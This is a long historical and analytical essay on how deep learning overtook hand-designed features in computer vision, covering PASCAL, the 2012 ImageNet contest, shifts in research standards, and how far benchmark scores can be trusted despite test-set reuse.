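From 2005 to 2012, a group of mostly European researchers ran the PASCAL Visual Object Classes challenge every year. The 2007 edition used 9,963 photographs from the website Flickr and covered 20 categories, including people, cats, bottles and buses. In one task, a program had to judge whether a photograph contained an object of a given category. In another, it had to draw a box around each such object.

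The organisers counted a box as correct if its overlap with the true box was more than half of the area the two covered together. If both boxes are 100 pixels square and one is 30 pixels too far to the right, they share 7,000 of the 13,000 pixels they cover, or 54 per cent, so the box counts as correct. An error of 40 pixels reduces the overlap to 43 per cent, which is too little. From 2008 the organisers also withheld the labels of the test images, so entrants couldn't tune their programs to them directly.

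The deformable part model of Pedro Felzenszwalb and colleagues was one of the most successful detectors. It combined a HOG template for the whole object with smaller templates for parts that could move a little. The training labels didn't include the positions of the parts, so these had to be estimated during training, which made the loss non-convex. Vision researchers used the model anyway because it did well in the challenge. In object detection, measured results mattered more than convexity several years before deep networks took over.

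Good benchmark results didn't always persuade reviewers. LeCun (2010) had conceded in a talk that nobody understood very well why backpropagation worked on highly structured networks such as convolutional ones. Early in 2012 LeCun withdrew a paper from CVPR and explained why in a letter to one of the organisers, which circulated online with names removed. The paper described a convolutional network that labelled every part of a scene. By LeCun's account, it beat all published results on three standard datasets and was about ten times faster than its competitors, but the reviewers objected that all its features were learned. LeCun announced that he would stop submitting papers to vision conferences until more reviewers took an interest in feature learning. This is an angry author's account, and the reviewers may have had other reasons. The machine learning conference ICML accepted the paper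 that year.

That June, CVPR held a full-day tutorial on the subject. In *Deep Learning Methods for Vision*, Fergus, Lee and colleagues (2012) said that SIFT and HOG underpinned many successful systems but captured only simple edge information, and that features for anything more complex, such as the parts of an object, had proved difficult to design.

### The ImageNet contest of 2012

ImageNet's annual contest was far larger than PASCAL's. In 2012 the organisers supplied about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, including 120 breeds of dog, and tested programs on 100,000 others. A program could name five categories for each photograph, and its top-5 error was the share of photographs for which none of the five was correct.

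A team from the University of Tokyo came second with a refined version of the bag of words. The team extracted SIFT and three other kinds of hand-designed features and summarised each kind in a Fisher vector, which records how many of an image's patches belong to each cluster and how they differ from the cluster's typical patch. Linear classifiers then scored the categories, and the team added up the scores.

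Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won with a convolutional network now known as AlexNet. It took colour images of 224 by 224 pixels as input and had five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. It had about 60 million parameters, or nearly 50 for every training image. Training with SGD took five to six days on two graphics processors, which were made for video games and can do many simple calculations at once.

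| Contest entry | Top-5 error (%) |
|---|---|
| Winner in 2010, hand-designed features | 28.2 |
| Winner in 2011, hand-designed features | 25.8 |
| Runner-up in 2012, hand-designed features | 26.2 |
| AlexNet, contest images only | 16.4 |
| AlexNet, with extra training images | 15.3 |

The images and categories changed somewhat between years, so the first two rows are only roughly comparable with the rest. The fairer figure for the Toronto group is 16.4 per cent, from five networks trained only on the contest's images. The more commonly quoted 15.3 per cent comes from averaging seven networks, two of which the group had first trained on a much larger collection of ImageNet photographs. On the MNIST digits, the best convolutional network had beaten the best SVM by 16 images. Even at 16.4 per cent, the Toronto group led by almost ten points, or nearly 10,000 images, far too many for luck with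 the test images to explain.

### What the result isolated

AlexNet differed from the runner-up in almost everything except the training images. The Toronto group measured the effect of some of its choices on the 2010 version of the contest, where a single network had an error of 17.0 per cent. Balancing the outputs of neighbouring units reduced the error by 1.2 points. Doubling the convolutional features and using a second processor also reduced it by 1.2 points, and averaging predictions over ten crops of each test image reduced it by 1.3. Units that replace negative values with zero, still unusual then, made a smaller network learn several times faster. The group also trained on shifted and mirrored copies of the images and used dropout, randomly switching off half the units in two of the layers during training. Without these two measures, the network fitted its training images much better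 than new ones.

None of the measured improvements comes close to ten points. The Gradient's *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them* attributes the breakthrough mainly to large datasets and powerful computers, since most of the basic ideas dated from the 1980s and 1990s. More data can't be the whole explanation, because the runner-up had the same images, but the network probably needed them more. In a later experiment, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus trained a similar network on Caltech-101 alone, with 30 images per category, and it got 46.5 per cent right. When they trained it on ImageNet first and then retrained only the last layer on Caltech-101, it got 86.5 per cent. The design was the same, so the difference came from features learned on the larger dataset. This also helps explain why LeCun's network had lost to hand-designed features on Caltech-101 a few years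 earlier.

In 2014, Ross Girshick and colleagues compared features more cleanly, using the PASCAL detection task. An earlier system had proposed boxes that might contain objects, described them with SIFT features, and classified them with an SVM. Girshick's group proposed boxes the same way and also classified them with an SVM, but took the features from a network trained on ImageNet and adjusted on PASCAL images. Average precision, a score that rewards finding many objects with few false alarms, rose from 35 to 50 per cent. As with LeCun's toys, the SVM was not what had limited the older system's performance. But the learned features benefited from more than a million additional labelled photographs, so even this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the method from that of its data.

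The contest is strong evidence against the worry that neural networks' non-convex loss would make training too unreliable for large and varied problems. It doesn't follow that non-convexity itself was an advantage, since non-convexity came with feature learning.

### Two objections

Jürgen Schmidhuber disputed that 2012 was the turning point. In 2015 LeCun, Bengio and Hinton wrote that vision and machine learning researchers had largely given up on convolutional networks until the 2012 ImageNet contest. Schmidhuber called this misleading in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*. Dan Cireşan and others in Schmidhuber's group had already trained convolutional networks on graphics processors and won a 2011 traffic sign recognition contest. Their networks misclassified about 0.5 per cent of the signs, compared with 1.2 per cent for people and 1.7 per cent for the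 next best team.

Schmidhuber is right that convolutional networks running on graphics processors had already won a public contest. But that contest challenged the rest of the field less than ImageNet did. It had 43 categories of sign, which are designed to be easy to tell apart, and each image was already cropped around a sign. The next best team, which included LeCun, had also used a convolutional network. ImageNet had 1,000 categories of ordinary photographs, and specialists in hand-designed features had been competing on it for several years.

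Tsotsos and colleagues object to the tests themselves. They report earlier experiments in which researchers photographed the same scenes with many combinations of shutter speed and sensor gain. Each of several well-known methods for finding distinctive points in an image worked well only within its own range of settings. Most photographs in PASCAL's 2007 set and in COCO, a later collection, had short exposures and standard automatic settings, which barely overlapped with the ranges in which the older methods did well. Deep networks had learned from photographs with those same settings, so Tsotsos and colleagues conclude that the theory-driven methods "never had a chance".

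Haralick's protocol would have revealed this kind of sensitivity, and it is fair to criticize researchers for not checking. But the sensitivity is less convincing as an explanation of the 2012 result. Tsotsos and colleagues didn't rerun the comparison with settings that suited the older methods, and they say only that the gap might have been smaller. Camera settings were missing for about two-thirds of the PASCAL photographs and two-fifths of COCO's. The runner-up on ImageNet had also trained its classifiers on the contest's own photographs, although its features were fixed. A method that works only at unusual camera settings also has a real disadvantage on the photographs people normally take.

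## Why the research communities changed their standards

In the 1990s, many machine learning reviewers wanted theorems as well as low error rates. The teams that lost the ImageNet contest had agreed in advance to be judged by error rate alone. Participants have described how the standards changed, and sociologists and philosophers have studied interviews, publications and citations to explain the change.

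### Complaints about reviewers

Leo Breiman, a statistician at Berkeley, refereed papers for NIPS in the early 1990s. In 1995 he wrote that he had been struck by the growing emphasis on mathematical theory, and that machine learning didn't depend on such theory for its progress. He didn't champion neural networks, and called those trained by backpropagation the field's current cure-all. But he thought theorists were neglecting the important questions, such as why networks with many parameters don't overfit and why backpropagation doesn't end up in poor local minima.

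According to Simard and colleagues, the organisers of NIPS pointed out in 2000 that having "neural networks" in a submission's title correlated negatively with acceptance. Mentioning SVMs correlated positively, as did mentioning Bayesian networks or variational methods, two approaches based on probability. This is the closest thing to a measurement from the period, but Simard and colleagues gave no figures, and the correlation could reflect either reviewers' prejudice or differences in the quality of the papers. Perhaps the most careful researchers had already moved to SVMs and left the routine applications to others. Testing for prejudice would have required sending reviewers the same paper under two titles.

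Langford blamed the reviewing process. In *Precision is not accuracy*, he compared mathematics to a gun, which is precise if it hits the same spot every time and accurate if it points at the target. Researchers often don't know how to analyse the real learning problem, so they analyse a slightly different one with great precision. Langford thought reviewers almost always preferred that kind of paper because precision is easy to check. One reader replied that reviewers for COLT, a learning theory conference, had called the reader's paper beautiful but rejected it because the proofs weren't difficult enough. Outsiders can't check this story, but Langford worked on theory himself, so he had less reason than LeCun to disparage theory.

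### Breiman's two cultures

Breiman worked as a consultant for thirteen years before joining Berkeley's statistics department. In one project for the Environmental Protection Agency, he had to predict whether a compound contained chlorine from its mass spectrum, a record of the weights of its fragments. His decision tree, which drew on 1,500 yes-or-no questions, was right 95 per cent of the time. When he described decision trees to a prominent statistician, the statistician's first question was "What's the model for the data?" In *The Two Cultures*, Kass (2021) also connects Breiman's later views with his work for the agency.

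In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) divided statisticians into two cultures. Members of the first assume that the data came from a particular random process, such as a linear formula plus noise, and estimate its parameters. Members of the second treat the process as unknown and look for any function that predicts well on held-out data. Breiman guessed that 98 per cent of statisticians belonged to the first culture, and he thought that relying on assumed processes had led them to irrelevant theory and doubtful conclusions. Their theorems were correct if the assumed process was the real one, but the usual checks could rarely show whether it was. When he simulated data with seven inputs and a curved relationship, the standard tests didn't reject a linear model until the curvature was extreme.

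He also pointed out that many different models often predict equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. He once trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights and found 32 distinct minima with about the same test error. This makes it hard to infer nature's mechanism from the weights. The result was also mildly reassuring to researchers who feared that training would usually end in a poor minimum, although the data had only three inputs.

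Breiman thought some theory was useful, and credited Vapnik's bounds with leading to SVMs, which he considered more accurate than neural networks. He also praised NIPS as the main meeting of a community that judged models by their predictions, though only six years earlier he had complained about the mathematics in its papers. This time he was probably comparing it with statistics journals, where every article seemed to begin by assuming a model. SVMs themselves, though admired for their theorems, came partly out of an experimental comparison. Guyon (2016), in *Data Mining History*, begins their history in Paris in 1989, when she was benchmarking neural networks against kernel methods.

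The journal printed four replies to Breiman. The most serious objection came from the British statistician D. R. Cox, who wrote that people often want predictions for conditions unlike those in the data. They may ask how an epidemic will develop, or what would happen to cancer rates if doctors used a tenth fewer X-rays. A held-out sample of past cases can't test such predictions, and Cox thought they became increasingly tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. Breiman agreed, and wrote that in those cases it was reasonable to build a model from the available data and scientific knowledge.

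Brad Efron of Stanford warned that new methods always look better than old ones, because researchers put more work into the exciting new method than into the dull standard one, and can easily choose favourable examples without meaning to. Emanuel Parzen distinguished management, which needs useful predictions soon, from science, which seeks understanding in the long run. He thought statistics had many cultures rather than two.

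Bruce Hoadley worked for Fair, Isaac, which had been scoring borrowers since the 1960s. Its engineers had always judged a formula by how well it did on a test sample, so he agreed with Breiman about what counts as evidence. But he disagreed with Breiman's claim that accurate predictors generally have to be complex. On one dataset, Hoadley's logistic regression with 162 weights slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000. The regression also did better than a smaller formula of the usual kind on test samples from one, two and three years later. Few benchmarks include such a check on changing conditions. Rudin (2025) also rejects the idea that accuracy generally requires complexity, in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*.

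### Two bets and the value of memories

Larry Jackel headed the group at Bell Laboratories in which Vapnik, LeCun and Guyon worked. He and Vapnik wrote *Learning Algorithms For Classification* (1995), a comparison of digit classifiers, with LeCun and other colleagues. On 14 March of that year, Jackel and Vapnik signed two bets, each for a fancy dinner, and LeCun signed as witness.

Jackel bet that within five years people would understand quantitatively why big neural networks trained on large databases worked reasonably well, with clear conditions and bounds. Vapnik bet that they wouldn't, but he would still win if he found the bounds himself. In a second bet, Vapnik wagered against Jackel that by March 2005 nobody in their right mind would use neural networks essentially like those of 1995.

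Jackel lost the first dinner because nobody in 2000 had the quantitative understanding he had hoped for. Bartlett's bounds for networks with small weights were far too loose to count. Vapnik lost the second because LeCun and others were still using convolutional networks much like the old ones in 2005, although the wording of that bet favoured Jackel, who needed only one sensible user to win. The sheet is better evidence than most of what people said later because it records what two experts expected before they knew the outcome. Vapnik was right that the theory would be slow to arrive, but wrong that people would therefore stop using the networks.

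Geoffrey Hinton showed the sheet to students in a 2012 lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation*. He said that serious machine learning researchers had abandoned backpropagation in the 1990s because computers were too slow and datasets too small, and that the popular explanation of its failure was largely wrong. Hinton had worked on networks throughout and knew at first hand what had held them back. But his explanation also suited him, since it attributes the failure to the equipment rather than the method. More generally, people whose neglected ideas never worked seldom lecture about them, so historians who rely only on accounts from researchers who succeeded will overestimate how often reviewers were wrong to reject something.

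*La revanche des neurones* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) opens with an anonymous researcher's account of the October 2012 meeting where Hinton's group presented its ImageNet result. The researcher, one of three interviewees who had all taken part in the revival of neural networks, was speaking more than five years later and misremembered some of the figures. The network had about 60 million parameters, not 100 million, and the best rival's error was 26.2 per cent, not 27.03. The account is right that the lead was ten points, and very likely right that the room was packed and that leading vision researchers objected that the method couldn't work for harder tasks. Accounts like this can show how people reacted to the result, but they are weaker evidence of why it persuaded them.

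Lipton's *Does Deep Learning Come from the Devil?* (KDnuggets, 2015) describes a view from the other side, which Vapnik gave at a conference in Berlin that year. Vapnik acknowledged that deep learning performed impressively on practical problems, but objected that it relied on brute force. He said that ideas of that kind came from the devil, because God is clever, and that a baby doesn't need billions of labelled examples. He compared studying machine learning to building a Stradivarius, and engineering practical systems to playing the violin, which a person can do beautifully without understanding how the instrument works.

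Vapnik thought the purpose of the field was to understand the mechanism of learning, so no one could have answered his objection with a benchmark score. His remark about babies is easier to test, since it concerns how many examples a learner needs. But the comparison may be unfair to neural networks, because a baby's brain may owe a good deal to evolution. When someone in the audience asked whether evolution had been a brute-force algorithm too, Vapnik declined to guess.

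Two years later, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht received an award at NeurIPS for a 2007 paper on making kernel methods faster. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) recounts how Rahimi and Recht recalled that the conference's "rigor police" had kept them honest about their bounds in 2007, and how they compared current deep learning to alchemy. LeCun called the comparison insulting and wrong, and answered that engineers have almost always built things before anyone could explain them, as with the telescope and the steam engine. The two sides disagreed about whether the change was for the better, but Rahimi and Recht remembered much the same pressure for theory in 2007 that LeCun had complained of that December. Because they were opponents, their agreement is stronger evidence of that pressure than either account alone.

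### How DARPA changed the rules for speech

Koch and Peterson, who study the sociology of science, interviewed 45 people from universities, companies and government, and concluded that the change in standards began with a funder, DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. Researchers themselves tend to remember the role of reviewers and rivals.

From the 1960s to the 1980s, DARPA gave large grants to a few leading groups and let them choose their own problems. An early director of its computing work had the motto "Fund people, not projects!" By the 1980s, some of the officials in charge couldn't judge the work they paid for, so they watched researchers present their results to one another and looked for signs of nervousness. When products disappointed investors in the late 1980s, much of the funding ended.

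Speech recognition already had a bad reputation. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Laboratories, had compared it to schemes for turning water into gasoline. In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA official with only a small budget for speech, proposed a way to see what the agency was getting for its money. His colleague Charles Wayne organised the first competition in 1987. People now call this approach the common task method, or benchmarking.

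The funder picks a narrow task, such as transcribing spoken sentences, and gives every team the same recordings and transcripts to develop its program on. Each team then runs its finished program on other recordings that the funder has held back, and a neutral body scores the output with a fixed formula. Afterward, the teams have to explain their methods to one another so that lower-scoring teams can copy whatever worked.

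The usual formula for speech is the word error rate:

(wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words actually spoken.

Suppose a speaker says "show the ships in the gulf" and the program prints "show ships in the golf now". It has left out one word, got one wrong and added one, which makes three errors in six words, a rate of 50 per cent. The formula counts the missing "the" the same as the mistake about the gulf, although only the second would matter to a naval officer. Koch and Peterson's interviewees knew that such measures were crude, but the measures had the advantage that nobody could argue with the result.

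The 1987 competition had two entrants. A group at Carnegie Mellon University used rules written by experts, and the company BBN used a hidden Markov model. Such a model treats speech as a sequence of unobserved states, each producing sounds with certain probabilities, and estimates those probabilities from recordings. BBN won narrowly. The next year, against five more teams, the hidden Markov model won decisively. John Makhoul, who had helped to build BBN's model, said that linguists who preferred theory had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". In speech research, the theory-driven side thus lost to measurement a quarter of a century before the same happened with ImageNet.

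Some researchers disliked the new arrangement. The linguist Mark Liberman recalled a colleague who said it was like being back in first grade. But money was scarce, so researchers went along with it. Competitions spread from speech to text processing and then to vision.

Machine learning researchers adopted a looser form of shared testing, with no contest and no secret answers. In 1987 David Aha and other students at the University of California, Irvine, began collecting datasets that anyone could download, now known as the UCI repository. Researchers typically ran a new algorithm against an older one on several of these datasets and counted the wins. In 2000 Pat Langley, the first editor of the journal *Machine Learning*, urged them to do more than hold such "bake-offs" and to explain why one method behaved differently from another.

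Most of the classic UCI datasets were tiny by later standards. Breiman took most of his test data from the repository, including 699 cases of breast tumours and 214 pieces of glass. He used them to show that a random forest, which combines the votes of many randomised decision trees, makes fewer errors than a single tree. A network that needs thousands of images to learn good features could not perform well with only 214 examples. Researchers who relied on such data tested their methods empirically, but under conditions that suited trees and SVMs.

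Benchmarks therefore didn't replace theory at once. Koch and Peterson think the leading methods of the 1990s and 2000s were all reasonably competitive in accuracy, because data and computers were limited, and that this let researchers weigh other considerations too. SVMs rose in the mid-1990s because they combined good results with attractive guarantees. This fits the results on handwritten digits, where a Gaussian SVM was only slightly more accurate than a plain network. A theorem is a sensible reason to choose between methods that close in accuracy, but it is much harder to justify choosing a method for its theorem if it makes ten more errors in every hundred.

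### Counts of papers, citations and careers

Koch and Peterson also searched for terms associated with five approaches to AI in about 90,000 papers published at 14 leading conferences between 1993 and 2018. They used a statistical model to estimate how often papers on each approach appeared and when the rate jumped. The rate for neural networks began to rise sharply in 2013, while the rates for the other approaches stayed roughly flat, so their share of the quickly growing field shrank.

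The timing supports the usual story about ImageNet. However, keyword counts show only what researchers chose to write about, and some papers with a fashionable label would once have carried another. The counts also can't show what researchers would have done given the same accuracy but less publicity. Koch and Peterson, relying mostly on interviews, argue that benchmarking came first and deep learning then suited it perfectly. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, an abstract from the same project, adds that the influence ran both ways. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, which large networks were best at, and the networks were so hard to interpret that reviewers had little except accuracy to judge them by.

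Cardon and colleagues studied the older dispute between symbolic AI, in which people write the rules, and "connectionist" systems such as neural networks. They took 27,656 publications that mentioned artificial intelligence, found the 100 most cited authors, and linked those who were regularly cited together. A clustering algorithm split the authors into two groups that matched the two sides of the dispute.

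Cardon and colleagues place Vapnik and Breiman in the same group as LeCun and Hinton. On this view, SVMs and neural networks belong to one movement that preferred learning from data to writing rules, and the argument over convexity was a disagreement within it. They also found that connectionist publications became clearly dominant in the mid-1990s, just when neural networks were losing favour at NIPS. Both can be true because their search covered scientific journals in general, and engineers or chemists could go on applying neural networks whatever NIPS reviewers thought. The prestige of theory may have been strongest in a fairly small community.

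Cardon and colleagues conclude that the change resulted from a long controversy in which researchers rebuilt their machines, goals and alliances, not from one scientific model being more valid than another. Their citation map can't show that validity wasn't the cause. It shows how researchers were grouped, and the same two groups would appear whether people had changed their minds because of test results or for some other reason.

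*Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2020) is a philosophical paper about what makes one method count as better than another. It describes SVMs, decision trees and deep networks as "model-types", each with researchers committed to improving it. Some model-types do best with little data and others with a lot, so any comparison depends on how much data and computing power is allowed, and researchers committed to different types will disagree about that. Dotan and Milli argue that ImageNet both revealed a good method and led researchers to judge methods under the conditions where deep networks do best, with plentiful data and computing power.

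As evidence, they point out that Schmidhuber's group had won four vision contests with deep networks between May 2011 and September 2012, but those wins had much less effect. They think the size of ImageNet explains the difference. The PASCAL challenge of 2010 had about 20,000 images, while that year's ImageNet contest had almost 1.5 million. When ImageNet's creators first described the collection in 2009, sceptics asked why anyone would want thousands of categories before programs could recognise even one object well.

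Dotan and Milli are right that the ranking of methods depends on the conditions, as the results on the small Caltech-101 dataset had shown. But they exaggerate how much the standard itself changed in 2012. Specialists in hand-designed features had already accepted accuracy as the measure in the PASCAL challenge and had entered ImageNet for two years before they lost, so nobody had to persuade them to adopt a rival's criterion.

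*The Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) traced 20 years in the careers of more than 5,000 scientists who had been active at leading machine learning venues in the decade before 2012. Those who had been most successful with older methods were slower to take up deep learning, and their papers then fell in the citation rankings. The scientists who did best moved towards deep learning but kept some connection with their earlier expertise. The fall in rankings doesn't mean that the older work was worse, since researchers in a field that has turned to deep learning will mostly cite papers on deep learning.

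### Which explanation fits best

The simplest explanation is that researchers followed the evidence. If so, each specialty should have changed soon after networks did best on its own tests, whereas a general fashion would have reached them all at about the same time. Speech researchers did begin to turn to deep networks before vision researchers. Koch and Peterson's 14 conferences include separate ones for vision, language and information retrieval, so a count for each would be a good test of this explanation. Networks didn't do best in every specialty. In 2022 Léo Grinsztajn and colleagues found that decision-tree methods still outperformed deep networks on medium-sized tables of data, with around 10,000 examples. Many people who worked with such tables had kept using these methods, which is hard to explain by fashion.

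Hardware helps explain why neural networks became better when they did. Sara Hooker argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that a research idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks needed graphics processors. Hooker gives the example of a 2012 Google project that used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned, among other things, to detect cats. A year later, another group did the same job with two ordinary cores and four graphics processors.

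One way to test this is to give the losing method the same resources. In 2014 Po-Sen Huang and colleagues reported that a kernel method with a very large number of random features matched deep networks on TIMIT, a standard speech dataset, which supports Hooker. The cluttered toy photographs are evidence against Hooker, since the SVM still did far worse than the network once it could be trained on all of them. The benefit of faster hardware also depends on the mathematics of the method. Going from MNIST to ImageNet multiplies the number of training examples by about 21, and the time for one pass of SGD grows in proportion if the network and image size stay the same. The number of products in a kernel SVM's dual problem grows about 450-fold, to 1.6 trillion. A faster processor therefore lets both methods use more data, but the increase is much larger for the network.

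In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton argued more broadly that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that can use ever more computation, through search or learning, had eventually beaten methods that relied on researchers' own knowledge. The lesson is bitter because building in knowledge helps at first and is satisfying. After a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997 by searching enormous numbers of positions, researchers who had tried to program human understanding of the game complained that this was brute force, as Vapnik did about deep learning.

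If Sutton is right, the method with more built-in knowledge should lead when resources are small and fall behind as they grow. Hooker's argument doesn't imply this pattern. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues compared convolutional networks with vision transformers, which have less knowledge of images built in. The convolutional networks did better when trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, but the transformers did better with 300 million. This reversal fits Sutton's argument, although it took more data as well as more computation. It also casts some doubt on explanations of the 2012 victory by feature learning alone, because the winning convolutional network also relied on built-in knowledge.

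Larger datasets also mattered, as Zeiler and Fergus found when they trained a network on ImageNet before testing it on Caltech-101. But the runner-up in the 2012 ImageNet competition had the same photographs as the winner, so data explains the victory only when combined with a method that could use it.

Industry money came too late to explain the 2012 ImageNet result. The winning group was three people at a university with two graphics processors. Google had started its deep learning laboratory in 2011, Facebook hired LeCun in 2013, and Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Money better explains why researchers then stayed with deep learning. Koch and Peterson estimate that Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion on AI research in 2022, compared with a little over $6 billion from the US government. A scientist at Apple told them that adding data and computation guarantees some improvement,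 but nobody can schedule an intellectual breakthrough. If money was the main reason, alternatives to neural networks should have survived better in subjects where these companies had little interest, even if networks scored as well there as elsewhere.

Dotan and Milli's explanation concerns values that accuracy doesn't measure. Enormous datasets can threaten privacy, and expensive computers concentrate power in the organisations that can afford them. A community that cared more about these harms might have given less weight to higher accuracy on ImageNet. Comparing people who have the same evidence and equipment but different obligations would help separate this explanation from the others. Hoadley's clients in credit scoring, for example, sometimes needed lawyers and regulators to approve a formula before they could use it. If values matter as much as Dotan and Milli think, lenders should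 have been slower than advertisers to adopt deep networks, even where the networks were equally accurate for both.

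## How far benchmark results can be trusted

People who adopted deep networks because of their test scores were relying on a theorem too. This theorem, about held-out data, is simpler than the theorems about SVMs and gives much tighter bounds on error. But it assumes that nobody uses the test results to choose or change a model, and researchers have routinely done so.

### The theorem behind a test score

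Suppose a researcher finishes a classifier before looking at the test set, and the n test examples come independently from the same source as future ones. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 then gives

probability that measured and true accuracy differ by ε or more ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

With n = 10,000, the right-hand side is 5 per cent when ε is 0.0136, so with 95 per cent confidence the measured accuracy is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true accuracy. The formula does not depend on the classifier, so it holds for both an SVM and a network with billions of parameters. The VC bound, which uses only training data, allowed a gap of 28 percentage points for a linear classifier trained on 60,000 examples.

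If the researcher tests k models, the chance that at least one score is off by ε or more has an upper bound k times as large. The margin grows only to 2.3 points for 1,000 models fixed in advance, and to 3.0 points for a million.

Researchers look at a score, change the model and test again on the same examples, so the new model depends on them. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) warned that scores on a public ranking can then keep rising while true performance stays the same.

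Suppose, as an extreme case, that coin tosses decided the labels of 10,000 test images, so that no classifier can be expected to do better than 50 per cent. A researcher submits 1,000 sets of random guesses and sees the score of each. About half score above 50 per cent by luck. The researcher keeps those, reverses every guess in the others, and takes a majority vote of all 1,000 sets. The vote gets about 60 per cent of the test images right, although it would get only 50 per cent of new ones. The theorem covered the original 1,000 sets but not the vote, because the researcher built the vote after seeing their scores.

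One can restore the guarantee by counting every model the researcher might have built. A test on 10,000 images has 10,001 possible scores, and each could lead to a different next model. By the tenth test there are about 10,001⁹ possible models, and the margin of error is 6.6 points. By the thousandth test the margin is 68 points, which is too wide to be useful.

In 2015 Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed the Ladder, a way for contest organisers to limit the damage. As the blog post *Adaptive data analysis via subsampling* describes it, the organiser announces a new, rounded score only if a submission beats the previous best by more than a set threshold, and otherwise repeats the old score. The trick with random guesses then fails, because nearly every submission gets the same reply.

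### A second ImageNet test set

By 2019 researchers had been tuning models on the same ImageNet images for most of a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked the results by building a new test set of 10,000 images. They collected photographs from the same website as the original images and from a similar period, and paid online workers to confirm the labels under nearly the same instructions. They also made 2,000 new test images for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. The table shows the percentage of ImageNet pictures for which a model's first guess was right.

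| Model | Original images | New images |
|---|---|---|
| PNASNet, best on the original images | 82.9 | 72.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1 | 24.1 |

Models scored 11 to 14 points lower on new ImageNet test images than on the old ones, and 3 to 15 points lower on new CIFAR-10 images, far more than chance would explain. Their ranking hardly changed. Each extra point on the old images corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet images and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 images, so the better models tended to lose less. This is evidence that tuning on the old test images did not cause the drop, because the newest models had the most tuning behind them and should then have lost the most. Recht and colleagues conceded that reusing the old test images might still have inflated every model's score by about the same amount.

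"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" suggests that its new images were slightly harder than the originals. It compares three new test sets that differ in the share of crowd workers who accepted each image's label. This share averaged 73 per cent in the main set, 85 in the second and 93 in the third. Compared with the original images, the models' average accuracy was 11.8 percentage points lower on the main set, 3.2 lower on the second and 2.1 higher on the third. All three sets contained correctly labelled photographs from the same pool, so a detail of the filtering changed average accuracy by about 14 points.

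A simple model shows how harder images could lower the scores but keep the ranking. In the model, every image has a difficulty and every classifier has a skill. On a bell-curve scale where 50 per cent accuracy is 0 and 84 per cent is 1, AlexNet falls from 0.16 to −0.15 and PNASNet from 0.95 to 0.59. Each loses about a third of a unit, which is roughly what one would expect if the new images were harder by the same amount for every classifier. Recht and colleagues offered the model only as an illustration.

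Recht and colleagues expected their main set to be as easy as the original, since workers had accepted its labels slightly more often. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found a flaw in the matching. Only about ten workers had judged each image, so many of the unfiltered web photographs that got a high score did so by chance. They compared this to flipping each coin in a pile of two-headed coins and a pile of fair coins ten times. A few fair coins will land heads every time, matching the two-headed ones, but they won't keep landing heads if flipped many more times.

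Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 new workers about each image, and the workers accepted 85.2 per cent of the original labels and 80.7 per cent of the new ones. After correcting for this difference, the researchers could not explain 3.6 points (±1.5) of the 11.7-point drop, so test-set reuse could account for at most those few points.

The new test set doesn't show how far AlexNet was ahead of hand-designed features in 2012, because Recht and colleagues had to write their own Fisher vector program, and its top-5 accuracy was 17 points below the published figure. In the original contest, AlexNet led by 10.9 points, or 9.8 without the extra training images. Neither luck nor reuse of the test set plausibly explains a lead that large. The organisers had kept the labels of the 100,000 test images secret, and with that many images the margin of error for a single fixed model is 0.4 points.

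### Reuse in 120 contests

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) studied 120 contests on Kaggle, a website where companies and teachers post prediction problems. Kaggle divides each test set into two parts, usually at random. Contestants see their score on the public part every time they submit, but they see their score on the private part, which decides the winner, only at the end. If contestants have overfitted to the public part, their public scores will be higher than their private ones. A random split makes the two parts equally hard, which avoids the main difficulty with the new ImageNet images.

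Thirty-four of the contests used accuracy as the score. In most, the average gap between public and private accuracy was under two points, and it was about as likely to favour the public score as the private one. Five had larger gaps. In one of these five, the split wasn't properly random, and the other four had very little independent test data. One of those four had about 4,000 test examples, but they were brain recordings from only seven people.

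The most popular contest, on predicting votes, drew 35,247 submissions, and even the top tenth scored almost the same on the public and private parts of the test set. In a contest about insurance purchases, the top submissions did about one point worse on the private part. Under a stricter statistical test, the gaps were often larger than chance would produce, especially among the top submissions, so some overfitting may well have happened, but the effect was small. Roelofs and colleagues suggested 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set.

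These results may make academic practice look better than it is. Kaggle contestants know that hidden data will decide the prize, so they have reason not to tune too closely to the public score. A researcher who tunes a model on a public test set and then publishes its score on that same set has less reason to limit the tuning.

### Why reuse did so little harm

Recht and colleagues suggested two reasons. Researchers may follow something like the Ladder without meaning to, because they mostly build on models that clearly beat the previous best and ignore the rest. They also test only a small part of the models they could build, since nearly all of them come from running SGD on the same training images rather than from combining random guesses by vote. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) added that image classifiers closely resemble one another. If two of them give the same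 answer on 95 per cent of images, chance can make their scores differ only on the other 5 per cent.

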